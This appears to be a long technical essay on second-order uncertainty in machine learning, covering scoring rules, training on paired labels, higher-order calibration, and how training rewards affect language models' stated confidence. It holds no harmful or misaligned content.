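Some developers train neural networks, called second-order learners, to output second-order distributions directly. For one X-ray, such a network might output that the chance of needing a cast is very close to 50 per cent, and for another that it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Training it requires a penalty that compares each output with what happened. For ordinary forecasts, a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score gives forecasters the lowest expected penalty when they report the probabilities they believe. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined whether the penalties in use also reward honest reports of ignorance.

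The simplest such penalty treats the report as a lottery. It draws a probability at random from the reported distribution, works out the Brier penalty for that probability, and averages over all possible draws. If the report has mean m and variance v, and the outcome y is 1 or 0, the result is

(m − y)² + v.

The variance adds to the penalty whatever happens, so the report with the lowest penalty never has any spread. Suppose coin C, which could have any bias, lands heads in seven of ten tosses. A Bayesian who began by treating every bias as equally likely now gives heads a probability of 67 per cent, and her distribution over the bias has a standard deviation of 13 points. Her report gets an average penalty of 0.228 on the ten tosses, while a report that the bias is certainly 70 per cent gets 0.210. After a single toss that lands heads, the lowest penalty goes to a report that the coin is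 certain to land heads every time.

Bengs and colleagues prove that the logarithmic penalty has the same defect, as does every other penalty under which averaging forecasts does at least as well, in expectation, as drawing one at random. Training with any of these penalties pushes the learner towards complete certainty, however many tosses it has seen.

Developers knew that these reports tended to be too narrow, and several added a second penalty for departing from a flat distribution, multiplied by a weight they chose. Bengs and colleagues require only that the reported uncertainty shrink on average as tosses accumulate, and that the report eventually converge on the true bias. They prove that the first requirement fails if the weight is too low and the second fails if it is too high.

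When the weight is high, a learner can do better by reporting ignorance it doesn't have. Suppose it has seen enough tosses to know a coin's bias exactly. If it reports a flat distribution instead, its average Brier penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.33 for a fair coin, but from 0.05 to 0.33 for a coin that lands heads 5 per cent of the time. If a precise report adds 0.1 to the penalty, the learner should be precise about the biased coin and vague about the fair one, even though it knows both equally well.

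In a simulation with ten tosses of a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the best report on a scale from 0 to 9.97 bits. It was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 7.4 with a weight of 0.1, and 9.96 with a weight of 10. They concede that some weights in between might satisfy both requirements, though they expect sharper proofs to narrow the gap. A developer could also lower the weight as data come in, but would then be setting the learner's uncertainty by hand.

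### One label per case

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) examined whether any other penalty could work. They concluded that there seems to be no strictly proper scoring rule for second-order distributions, that is, no rule under which an honest report does better than every other.

We can see why from the expected penalty for a single toss. If a forecaster reports some second-order distribution R, and her own probability of heads is m, she expects a penalty of

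m × (penalty for R if heads) + (1 − m) × (penalty for R if tails).

The expected penalty doesn't depend on the spread of her beliefs about the bias. For coins A, B and C, m is one half, so any given report has the same expected penalty whichever coin she thinks she has. If "certainly fair" were the uniquely best report for someone who believes she has coin A, it would also be uniquely best for someone who believes she has coin C, who would therefore gain by lying. The ordinary Brier score of the mean forecast rewards neither this lie nor the truth about the spread.

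With only one label per case, evaluators also can't tell whether a model is uncertain because the cases are ambiguous or because it lacks knowledge. Suppose a model assigns a 50 per cent chance that the patient needs a cast to each of 1,000 scans, and one doctor labels each scan. About 500 labels will be "cast" whether every scan is ambiguous or every scan is clear but the model can't interpret it. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a second label from an independent doctor easily separates the two cases.

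| 1,000 scans with a 50% forecast | First label is "cast" | Two labels agree | Two labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| All clear, but the model can't read them | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |

When a model gives the same forecast for 1,000 scans, their true probabilities may still differ. How widely they differ is a matter of fact, and two labels per scan are enough to estimate it, even if we can't measure the true probability for any one scan. Bengs and colleagues argued that judging a second-order distribution would require a sample of true probabilities, which could not exist because a coin has only one bias. They concluded that learning about one's own ignorance has to be Bayesian, with an answer that depends on the prior. That seems right for a single coin, but not for many scans that share a forecast.

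### Predicting pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They compare it to an exam in which a student can peek at a neighbour's paper. A student who doesn't know the answer can improve her guess by looking, while an expert gains nothing. The method has four steps:

1. The developer collects two independent answers to each training case, for example from two people who label the same picture.
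2. She trains the model to predict both answers. It predicts the first from the case alone, and the second from the case and the first answer. The training penalty is the logarithmic score for the pair.
3. For a new case, she picks a possible answer y and reads off p(y), the probability that the model gives it as the first answer. She then enters y as though somebody had given it, and reads off p(y given y), the probability that the second answer is also y.
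4. She calculates V(y) = p(y) × [p(y given y) − p(y)].

The developer needs real pairs only for training. V(y) is the model's estimate of how widely the true probability of y varies among cases like this one. Multiplying out the formula shows why. The first term, p(y) × p(y given y), is the probability that both answers are y. If the two answers are independent for any particular case, this is the average of the squared true probability. The second term is the square of the average true probability, and their difference is the variance.

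| Coin | p(heads) | p(heads given heads) | V(heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/12 |

The true chance of heads for a B coin is always 50 points away from the forecast, and the square of 0.5 is 1/4.

A model is *second-order calibrated* if the true probabilities of the cases it treats alike have the mean and variance that it predicts. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration when predicting pairs of outcomes from the same case. An evaluator can therefore test a model's estimate of its own ignorance by counting outcomes, just as she would test a forecast of rain. If a model predicts that some coins are like coin C, a third of them should land heads both times when each is tossed twice.

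Honest reports also have the lowest expected penalty when the penalty depends on pairs of outcomes. For two tosses of a C coin, a forecaster expects a logarithmic penalty of 1.330 if she reports the right probabilities and 1.386 if she pretends that the coin is fair. For two tosses of a fair coin, she expects 1.386 if she reports honestly and 1.445 if she pretends to have a C coin. This is consistent with the results of Bengs and colleagues, which cover penalties that depend on one outcome.

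An evaluator who has two answers for each case can also check a model that never trained on pairs. She subtracts the forecast from each answer, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and multiplies the two errors. With a forecast of 50 per cent, the product is 0.25 when the tosses match and −0.25 when they don't. It averages 0 for A coins, 1/4 for B coins and 1/12 for C coins, which are the correct variances. For any forecast, the product equals, on average, the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability.

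Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct the variances that an imperfect model reports. For yes-or-no questions, they obtain error bars for the true probabilities that hold whatever process produced the data. An earlier theorem had shown that such error bars cannot be informative when the data contain only one answer per case. But the bars are wide. By the basic formula for a calibrated model, the true probability is more than √(V/β) from the forecast in at most a fraction β of cases. If V is 0.0005, the true probability is within 10 points of the forecast in at least 95 per cent of cases. For coin C, the same formula gives a distance of more than 100 points, which excludes no possible probability.

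### Tests on pictures and sentences

To test the method directly, we need cases whose true probabilities we know. Johnson and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 tiny pictures of things like trucks and deer, each labelled by more than 50 people. If 40 of 50 people call a picture a deer, the true probability of the label "deer" is about 80 per cent. A good model should predict that fraction and estimate how far off its prediction is.

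They first trained the networks on a related set of pictures, then trained them on half of the main set and tested them on the other half. In a harder version, they added categories, which made the labels more random, and scrambled the middle of each picture so that the networks would learn less. The table compares each method's reported variance with its actual squared error, both summed over the categories. The "distance-aware" network is designed to be less certain about pictures far from its training data.

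| Method | Reported, original task | Actual | Reported, harder task | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Second-order learner | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Distance-aware network | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Plain network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Distance-aware network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

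The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance stayed at 0.014 and its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03, so the developer could not have detected the problem from either number. The cleanest comparison is between the two distance-aware networks, which had the same accuracy on the original task (94.9 per cent) and both used two labels per picture. They differed only in that one received the labels as separate examples and the other received them as pairs. The improvement in the reported variance of the network trained on pairs therefore came from the pairing and not from extra data.

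Training on pairs led some networks to memorise the small training set and output negative variances, which are impossible, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage them.

They also trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were true statements chosen at random, such as "That's an even number" or "It is spelled S I X". Any particular sentence gets a low probability here, even when the model has learned the digit, because there are so many true things to say. Comparing the probability before and after the model sees the same sentence removes this difficulty. The ratio

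p(y) / p(y given y)

is 1 if the model knows how likely the answer is, and falls as its ignorance grows. For a calibrated model, the share of its answers that the real source would never give is at most 1 minus the average ratio.

The model hadn't learned the 2,506th digit. It gave "That's an even number" a probability of 2.5 per cent, which rose to 4.8 per cent once it had seen that sentence as the first answer. The ratio of the first probability to the second was 0.53. For "That's spelled S E V E N", the probability rose from 0.2 to 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.09. These ratios are close to the chance that each sentence is true of a random digit, which is one in two for an even number and one in ten for a seven.

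Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit that the ratio implies. Johnson and colleagues could keep more answers at a given error rate by selecting them with the ratio than by ranking them by probability or by agreement among repeated samples. But the model was not fully calibrated on pairs of sentences, even in this artificial task. Some ratios were above 1, which can't happen with a calibrated model, and a few exceeded 10,000, usually because the first answer was garbled.

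In a third experiment, a model learned to imitate experts who cross a frozen lake and always know which patch of ice is unsafe. The model could see the patch only half the time. Plain imitation would have sent it across at random when it couldn't see the patch. When Johnson and colleagues accepted only routes with a ratio within 0.05 of 1, the model crossed if the patch was visible and walked round the lake if it was hidden.

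### More than two answers

Pairs of tosses can be used to estimate the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not the rest of their distribution. Suppose half of a mint's coins land heads 21 per cent of the time and the other half 79 per cent. These coins have the same mean and variance as C coins, so pairs of tosses can't be used to distinguish the two supplies. Even three tosses of each coin don't help, because both supplies are symmetrical around 50 per cent. Four tosses do help, because all four land heads for 20.0 per cent of C coins and 19.4 per cent of the mint's.

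Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A model is *higher-order calibrated* if, among the cases for which it reports a given second-order distribution, the true probabilities have that distribution. If it reports "half 21 per cent, half 79 per cent" for a group of coins, half of them must have a bias of 21 per cent and the other half a bias of 79 per cent.

They prove that this property gives the entropy split of uncertainty a meaning outside the model. The irreducible part of the model's uncertainty about a case equals the average entropy of the true probabilities in the case's group. The reducible part equals the average distance of those probabilities from the group's mean, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem assumes nothing about how the data arise, so it also covers misspecified models. But the reducible part depends on the model, because a model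 that sorts cases into finer groups will have less of it.

A model can get the irreducible part right and still make wrong forecasts. Suppose it is certain of a cast for every scan that clearly needs none, and certain of no cast for every scan that clearly needs one. Its irreducible part would be zero, which is correct because the scans are unambiguous, but all its forecasts would be wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues show that a model is higher-order calibrated exactly when its irreducible part is right under every concave measure of uncertainty, including measures that treat "cast" and "no cast" differently.

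A developer can approximate the property by collecting k independent answers for each case, grouping the cases that receive similar forecasts, and recording the fraction of "yes" answers for each case. The fractions in a group become the model's report for that group. If ten doctors read each scan, a group of ambiguous scans produces many fractions near five in ten, while a group of clear scans that the model can't read produces only zero in ten and ten in ten.

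For yes-or-no questions, having only k answers per case adds an average error of at most 1/(2√k) to the reported probabilities. That is 5 percentage points with 100 answers and half a point with 10,000. Two answers per case are enough to split the uncertainty if we measure it by the Brier penalty, which depends only on the mean and variance, but measuring it by entropy takes more than two.

The number of cases can become a bigger obstacle than the number of answers per case. With ten answers per case and two possible labels, the formula of Ahdritz and colleagues gives about 2,100 cases in each group as sufficient to come within 0.1 of the right distribution, on their scale of distance, with 95 per cent confidence. With ten possible labels, it gives nearly 13 million. These numbers are not minimums, so a developer may need far fewer cases.

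The method did work on CIFAR-10H, where Ahdritz and colleagues sorted the pictures into 100 groups by the label the network rated most likely and its confidence in that label. The estimates of irreducible uncertainty improved as they used more answers per picture, with noticeable gains beyond two. The pictures with the most reducible uncertainty relative to irreducible uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight close-up, which people recognised easily. Those with the least were mostly blurred or ambiguous, but a few, including one of a cat in a person's arms, looked clear even though people had disagreed about how to label them.

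### When every model makes the same mistake

Most developers have only one answer per case, and many use an ensemble of networks and treat disagreement among them as a measure of ignorance. This fails if the networks all make the same error. Suppose the chance of rain alternates between 10 and 90 per cent from one village to the next along a mountain road, and the ensemble can fit only smooth curves. Its networks fit different curves when there is little data, but with enough data they all predict 50 per cent everywhere. Their disagreement falls to zero, but every forecast is still wrong by 40 percentage points.

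Data on pairs of days from the same village would reveal the error. If the days are independent, their weather matches 82 per cent of the time, so a model trained on such pairs would give V = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is 0.4 squared.

Johnson and colleagues demonstrate this on artificial data in which the chance of a "yes" varies slowly in some places and rapidly in others. They fitted an ensemble and a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method whose prior covers whole curves. Even with plenty of data, both gave low uncertainty in the region where they fitted badly. The Gaussian process was updated correctly by Bayes' rule, but its prior excluded the true curve, just as the forecaster's prior excluded the true chance of rain by allowing only 10 or 20 per cent. A second-order learner made the opposite error, giving high uncertainty in a region where it fitted well. Young's networks, which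 all came to predict 50 per cent, are another example of models agreeing without having learned the answer.

Disagreement also depends on choices that have little to do with ignorance. Heiss and colleagues note that networks disagree more if each trains on a different sample of the data, and that the learning rate and other settings also affect how much they disagree. Developers usually choose these settings for accuracy, so there is no reason to expect the right amount of disagreement. Their method, JUCAL, corrects the disagreement with the second of its two constants.

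Suppose two networks both give a familiar case 80 per cent, but give an unfamiliar case 97 and 35 per cent, an average of 66 per cent. JUCAL converts the probabilities to log-odds and multiplies each network's distance from the average log-odds by a constant. If the constant is 2, the familiar case stays at 80 per cent because the networks agree on it, while the average for the unfamiliar case falls to 53 per cent.

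On most of the text data sets, an ensemble of five networks corrected with JUCAL did better than an uncorrected ensemble of fifty, and took about a tenth of the computation to run. When the fifty-network ensembles were trained on ten times as much data, the part of the uncertainty that Heiss and colleagues attribute to ignorance fell on all six data sets, while the rest showed no regular trend.

We would hope to see that pattern, but it doesn't show that the split is correct. JUCAL chooses its two constants to minimize the logarithmic penalty of the averaged forecast on cases with one label each, and single labels can't separate ambiguity from ignorance. Outcomes can confirm a real improvement in the averaged forecast, but an evaluator would still need repeated answers to check the size of the second number. JUCAL also can't help in the mountain villages, because the disagreement there is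 zero and stays zero when multiplied by a constant.

### Events that happen only once

Developers can easily get repeated answers from people who label pictures. When they train a small model to imitate a large one, they can also ask the large model the same question repeatedly. But Alice, who wanted to know her chance of dying within twelve months, will have only one outcome, because nobody can repeat the year. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't apply to health outcomes like this. They argue that the limit is inherent in the task, because a model that can't tell certain patients apart gets the same data whether those patients all share one risk or have very different ones.

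Even when a second answer is available, it may not show whether the first is correct. Comparing two doctors' readings of the same scan measures how much doctors disagree. If both learned the same mistaken rule, they will agree on a wrong diagnosis, and a model trained on their labels will treat the scan as unambiguous. The guarantees apply to the process that produced the answers, which may not give the correct diagnosis.

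A second answer adds nothing when a question has one correct answer and a reliable source gives it every time. In that case p(y given y) is 1 and V(y) is p(y) × [1 − p(y)], so the variance adds nothing to the probabilities of a model that is calibrated on such questions. Assuming one correct answer doesn't work for the labels in CIFAR-10H, because people disagree about them. On the original task, a network that made this assumption for each picture gave a variance estimate of 0.142, when its actual squared error was 0.065.

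A forecaster who reports a spread of possible "true probabilities", as Alice does, often commits herself to predictions about evidence, so it goes too far to dismiss the spread as untestable and therefore meaningless, as some people would. For example, the model that gave a patient a 30 per cent chance of a fracture also predicted that a second scan would change this to 10 or 50 per cent with equal probability. Each patient's case happens only once, but an evaluator can give second scans to 1,000 patients with the same report. The forecast should move to 10 per cent for about 500 of them, of whom about 50 should have fractures, and to 50 per cent for the rest, of whom about 250 should. If nearly all the forecasts move to 29 or 31 per cent instead, the original 30 per cent may still be calibrated, but the prediction about what the scan would reveal was wrong. Where hospitals already have second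 scans on record, an evaluator can run the same test by withholding those results from the model at first.

Checking is harder when no further evidence is available. Suppose one forecaster says that every woman like Alice has a 2 per cent chance of dying this year, and another says that half of them have no chance and half have a 4 per cent chance. Both expect 200 deaths among 10,000 women, and no count of deaths can favour either. A blood test that sorted the women into groups with death rates of 1 and 3 per cent would show that the first forecaster was wrong. But if nobody ever finds such a test, the second forecaster can always reply that the right one hasn't been invented.

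It seems fair to call their disagreement untestable for now, but empty only if no possible measurement could bear on it. A developer who wants to report a second number for events like Alice's death has to rely on checks made on cases where answers repeat. A hospital might find that its model is second-order calibrated on scans that two doctors have read, and then use the same model to forecast deaths. But the check covers only the groups of scans and the source of answers it used, so the reported spread for Alice would still depend on the model's assumptions.

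## What language models' confidence tracks

Nobody can repeat Alice's year, but researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. These tests show whether the model's confidence matches its error rate and, with more work, can show whether that confidence behaves like a degree of belief. The results depend heavily on how the developer trained the model and how the researcher measures its confidence.

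### Calibration from predicting text

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining, when a model learns only to predict text. After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, GPT-4's probabilities for the options A to D matched its success rate less closely.

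*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's two plots and explains why pretraining tends to produce calibration. Pretraining applies the logarithmic penalty to the probabilities a model gives to the training texts. Suppose a model gives 60 per cent of its total probability to the texts it considers fairly likely, but these make up only 50 per cent of the training data. Multiplying the probability of each of these texts by 2/3, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, would reduce their share to 50 per cent and lower the average penalty by about 0.02 nats. Because such a simple change lowers the penalty, training will tend to make it if the model is flexible enough.

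This argument covers only one threshold for "fairly likely", and a model that gave every text the same probability would also pass the test. The argument also concerns which text comes next rather than what is true. If the training pages are wrong about some subject three times in ten, a model could match them perfectly and be wrong just as often.

A language model trained on error-free text can still make false statements. If a person's birthday isn't in the training data and can't be inferred from it, the best the model can do is spread its probability over 365 days. When it writes a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's rate of falsehoods is roughly at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get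 at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text it learned from.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

After pretraining, developers could train a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right on each of 100 questions would average 30 points if it guessed and score none if it abstained. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and the other gives partial credit at most.

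They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. For a target of 75 per cent the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), so the 100 guesses would score 30 − 210 = −180.

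The argument explains why models guess, but it doesn't fully explain why they state high confidence. If the grader checks only whether the answer is right, the same answer gets the same score whether the model adds "30 per cent sure" or "99 per cent sure", so the grading doesn't reward any particular number.

### Adding confidence to the reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that does depend on the model's stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer.

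They trained one version with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another version also stated a confidence q and lost the Brier penalty, so it received 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (p − q)².

The best confidence to state is therefore p. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. A reward based on the Brier penalty alone would not always favour that answer, because a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0 per cent confidence, and lose nothing. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one causes a similar problem. An answer with an even chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0 per cent confidence would earn 0.

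The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six other question sets covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense. AUROC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Training | HotpotQA: share right | Calibration error | AUROC | Other six: share right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
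| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model that judges its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had the results we would expect if it said "100 per cent" every time. Such a model would have an AUROC of 0.50 and, if it was right 63 per cent of the time, a calibration error of 0.37. Training lowered the real model's calibration error on HotpotQA, but only because it got more answers right while its confidence stayed near the top of the scale.

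The first row is compatible with the finding that pretraining produces calibration, because that finding concerned the probabilities a model computes for the next piece of text. A number the model writes after its answer is itself a piece of text, and pretraining rewards the model for matching the numbers people write in such places, which needn't match its own success rate.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Damani and colleagues had also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. When they told the trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model with the right-or-wrong reward to write the analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

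In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained another small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with an algebraically equivalent reward. (Junyu Guo, the first author, is not the Guo who studied neural networks in 2017.) They tested it on 500 questions from each of five collections. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures for right and wrong answers.

| Collection | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Share right after | Average confidence after |
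|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.543 | 0.089 | 14.4% | 23% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.407 | 0.164 | 28.0% | 44% |
| HotpotQA | 0.459 | 0.085 | 35.6% | 38% |
| Natural Questions | 0.367 | 0.033 | 48.2% | 50% |
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.211 | 68.4% | 48% |

Before the training, the model was overconfident on all five collections, so the overconfidence is unlikely to be a chance result from a single test. Afterwards, its confidence was usually higher on easier collections, but it didn't vary enough. It was 16 points too high on 2WikiMultihopQA and 20 points too low on TriviaQA, where the calibration error hardly changed because the training had replaced overconfidence with underconfidence. Across all five collections, average confidence was about 41 per cent and accuracy about 39 per cent, so an evaluator who looked only at these averages would have missed both errors.

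The paper's other tables give different figures for what seem to be similar tests, including a calibration error of 0.036 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. These differences don't matter much for the drop in confident mistakes, because the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 70 per cent fell from 88.6 per cent before the training to 3.9 per cent afterwards.

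Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences by a single constant, takes less compute than training with the new reward. In one comparison it cut the calibration error from 0.357 to 0.185, but 69 per cent of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 50 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the model trained with the new reward. Temperature scaling can't change how answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

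### Learning what it doesn't know

Training of this kind could lower the calibration error in two ways. The model might learn to recognise the answers it is likely to get wrong, or it might learn that it is right about 60 per cent of the time on questions like those in its training and state that figure as its confidence. Testing the model on a new subject can distinguish the two. If it has learned only the old success rate, its confidence on the new subject won't separate right answers from wrong ones.

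Lin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on questions that mostly involved addition and subtraction, then tested it on two other sets of arithmetic questions. One set involved multiplication and division. The other had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, which were much easier for GPT-3. The table compares the trained model with a constant forecast, which always gives the single number that worked best on the training questions.

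| Test | Brier score, trained model | Brier score, constant | Calibration error, trained model | Calibration error, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several right answers | 0.220 | 0.341 | 0.164 | 0.311 |
| Multiplication and division | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.190 | 0.085 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model's calibration carried over reasonably well. That is fair for the questions with several right answers, although the model was underconfident on them. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was no better than the constant's, and its calibration error was more than twice as large. A second table in the paper gives the trained model a better Brier score and calibration error on multiplication and division (0.127 and 0.106) but worse ones on the questions with several right answers (0.290 and 0.240), so the evidence is mixed.

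They also found that 50 worked examples in the prompt did almost as well as training on thousands. They suggest that GPT-3 already had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and that the examples showed it how to use it.

Damani and colleagues' results show more clearly what carries over. Between HotpotQA and the six other collections, the AUROC of the model trained with the Brier penalty hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.68, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Its confidence still separated better answers from worse ones about as well as before, but no longer matched its success rate. For a version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, AUROC fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60 on other subjects, and calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

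So the training seems to teach a model something about which questions it can't answer correctly, and also how often it errs on questions like those it trained on. Only the first is useful in a new subject. The evidence is limited, because the six collections include general-knowledge questions fairly similar to HotpotQA's, and an average over six can hide a failure on one. But the model can't have relied only on detecting a missing paragraph, because most of the other questions came without any paragraphs.

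If a model still tends to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones in a new subject, a developer may be able to correct its stated confidence using a few hundred questions from that subject with known answers.

Guo and colleagues provide two further pieces of evidence that training can bring out information a model already has. They asked the model each question repeatedly and measured how often it was right. Before the training, it was right only 24 per cent of the time on questions where it stated a confidence of at least 70 per cent. Afterwards it was right 78 per cent of the time on such questions, so high stated confidence had become a useful sign that the model could answer the particular question. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after training, at the point where it writes its confidence, and found that the overall pattern had barely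 changed. They take this to mean that the training sharpened a weak signal that was already there, though they warn that it doesn't prove the stated number is the model's true probability of being right.

### Free-form answers

These tests used short answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. Users often get whole paragraphs, which can express the same answer in countless ways. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, start from what the user wants from an answer, in much the same way as the doctor's choice about a cast started from the costs of each mistake. Their method has three steps:

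1. Draw several answers to the same question from the model.
2. Score how similar the answers are in the respect that matters to the user.
3. Take the average similarity between one answer and the others as the score the model expects for that answer. The shortfall from a perfect score is the model's subjective uncertainty.

Suppose a user asks who wrote a certain novel. Seven of the model's ten answers name Jane Austen and three name Charlotte Brontë, each with different supporting details. Counting identical texts would suggest complete uncertainty, because no two answers match. Some earlier methods treat two answers as the same only if each implies the other, so the different details would make them overstate the uncertainty too. But if the similarity score depends only on the author's name, which is all the user asked for, the model's expected score for "Austen" is about 70 per cent.

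The model is calibrated in this sense if its expected score matches, on average, the score its answers get when compared with correct ones. Wang and Holmes tested this on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, drawing ten answers to each question and using GPT-4o mini to score their similarity. The expected score was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence on every dataset except TruthfulQA.

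TruthfulQA's questions are designed to draw out common misconceptions. A model that has learned one of these may repeat it in all ten answers, and the method will then yield near certainty.

The same experiments cast some doubt on the claim that later training ruins calibration. An earlier study found that the calibration error of token probabilities rose by 0.1 to 0.2 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. When Wang and Holmes compared Llama-3.1-70B before and after instruction tuning, their measure worsened much less, again except on TruthfulQA. The earlier study used an older model, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference. But instruction tuning changes how a model words its answers, which can distort the probabilities of particular words even when its uncertainty about the facts hasn't changed.

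### Coherence and evidence

Calibrated confidences may still not form a coherent set of beliefs. If only one answer to a question can be right, the probabilities of the rival answers can't add up to more than 100 per cent. Damani and colleagues checked this by drawing several answers to the same question and adding up their stated confidences. For the model trained with the Brier penalty, the totals were close to 100 per cent on HotpotQA. On other subjects they often exceeded 100 per cent, though by less than for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

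This check can reveal errors that an ordinary calibration test would nearly miss. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question on nine attempts out of ten and a rival answer on the tenth, always with 80 per cent confidence. The usual answer is right 80 per cent of the time and the rival 20 per cent. Over all attempts, the model is right 74 per cent of the time, 6 points below its stated confidence. But its confidences in the two answers add up to 160 per cent on every question, so they can't both be its degrees of belief.

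Coherence also restricts how forecasts change as data arrive. Researchers have often suggested that language models do something close to Bayesian updating when they learn from examples in a prompt. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) examines this idea using martingales, the fair-game processes used in the proof of Dawid's theorem.

Suppose a prompt lists ten coin tosses, seven of them heads, and the model gives the next toss a 67 per cent chance of heads. We let the model generate that toss itself, add it to the list, and read off the new forecast. A Bayesian who began by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely would move to 69 per cent after a head and 62 per cent after a tail. Weighted by the chances of a head and a tail, these average 67 per cent, her original forecast. If the model moved to 75 and 60 per cent instead, the average would be 70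 per cent, and its forecasts would drift upwards although it had received no new information. The forecasts of a coherent agent that treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant can't drift like this, whatever its prior.

Passing such a test doesn't show that a model learns well, since a model that always gave 50 per cent would also pass. Wang and Holmes report that an earlier version of the martingale study, on artificial numerical data, supported the Bayesian idea when the models generated only a few further data points. This restriction is significant because a coherent agent would pass however many points it generated.

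A model's confidence can also rise when it gets useful information, as a degree of belief should. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". This estimate rose when the prompt included a relevant document or hints for solving a math problem. The skill partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the estimates were poorly calibrated there, so the size of such a change may be less reliable than its direction.

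Extra information can also make a model's answers worse. Guo and colleagues measured how often an untrained model's answers exactly matched the correct ones, with and without documents from a search. The documents raised its score on HotpotQA from 23.4 to 34.0 per cent, but lowered it on TriviaQA from 54.8 to 43.0 per cent. An ideal Bayesian wouldn't expect extra evidence to make her answers worse, because she allows for how often such evidence is misleading. The untrained model seems to have relied too much on poor documents, or to have failed to recall facts it would otherwise have remembered.

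### Deciding when to ask for examples

If models get only some benefit from extra information, it would be useful to know in advance which questions it will help with. Wang and Holmes tried to predict this from the model's own uncertainty. They asked models to translate 500 English sentences into Tamil and 500 into Kurdish. A prompt with 128 example translations usually gave better results than one with 4 but cost more, so they wanted to use it only for the sentences that would benefit most.

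To estimate the reducible part of the uncertainty about a sentence, they used the following procedure:

1. A language model rewrites the sentence to produce four similar ones.
2. The model being tested translates these four, and they add its translations to the prompt as if they were real examples.
3. The model translates the original sentence eight times using the longer prompt.
4. They repeat these steps until they have five different prompts, and then compare two expected scores. One is for the single translation that does best on average over all five prompts. The other is the average for the best translation under each prompt separately.

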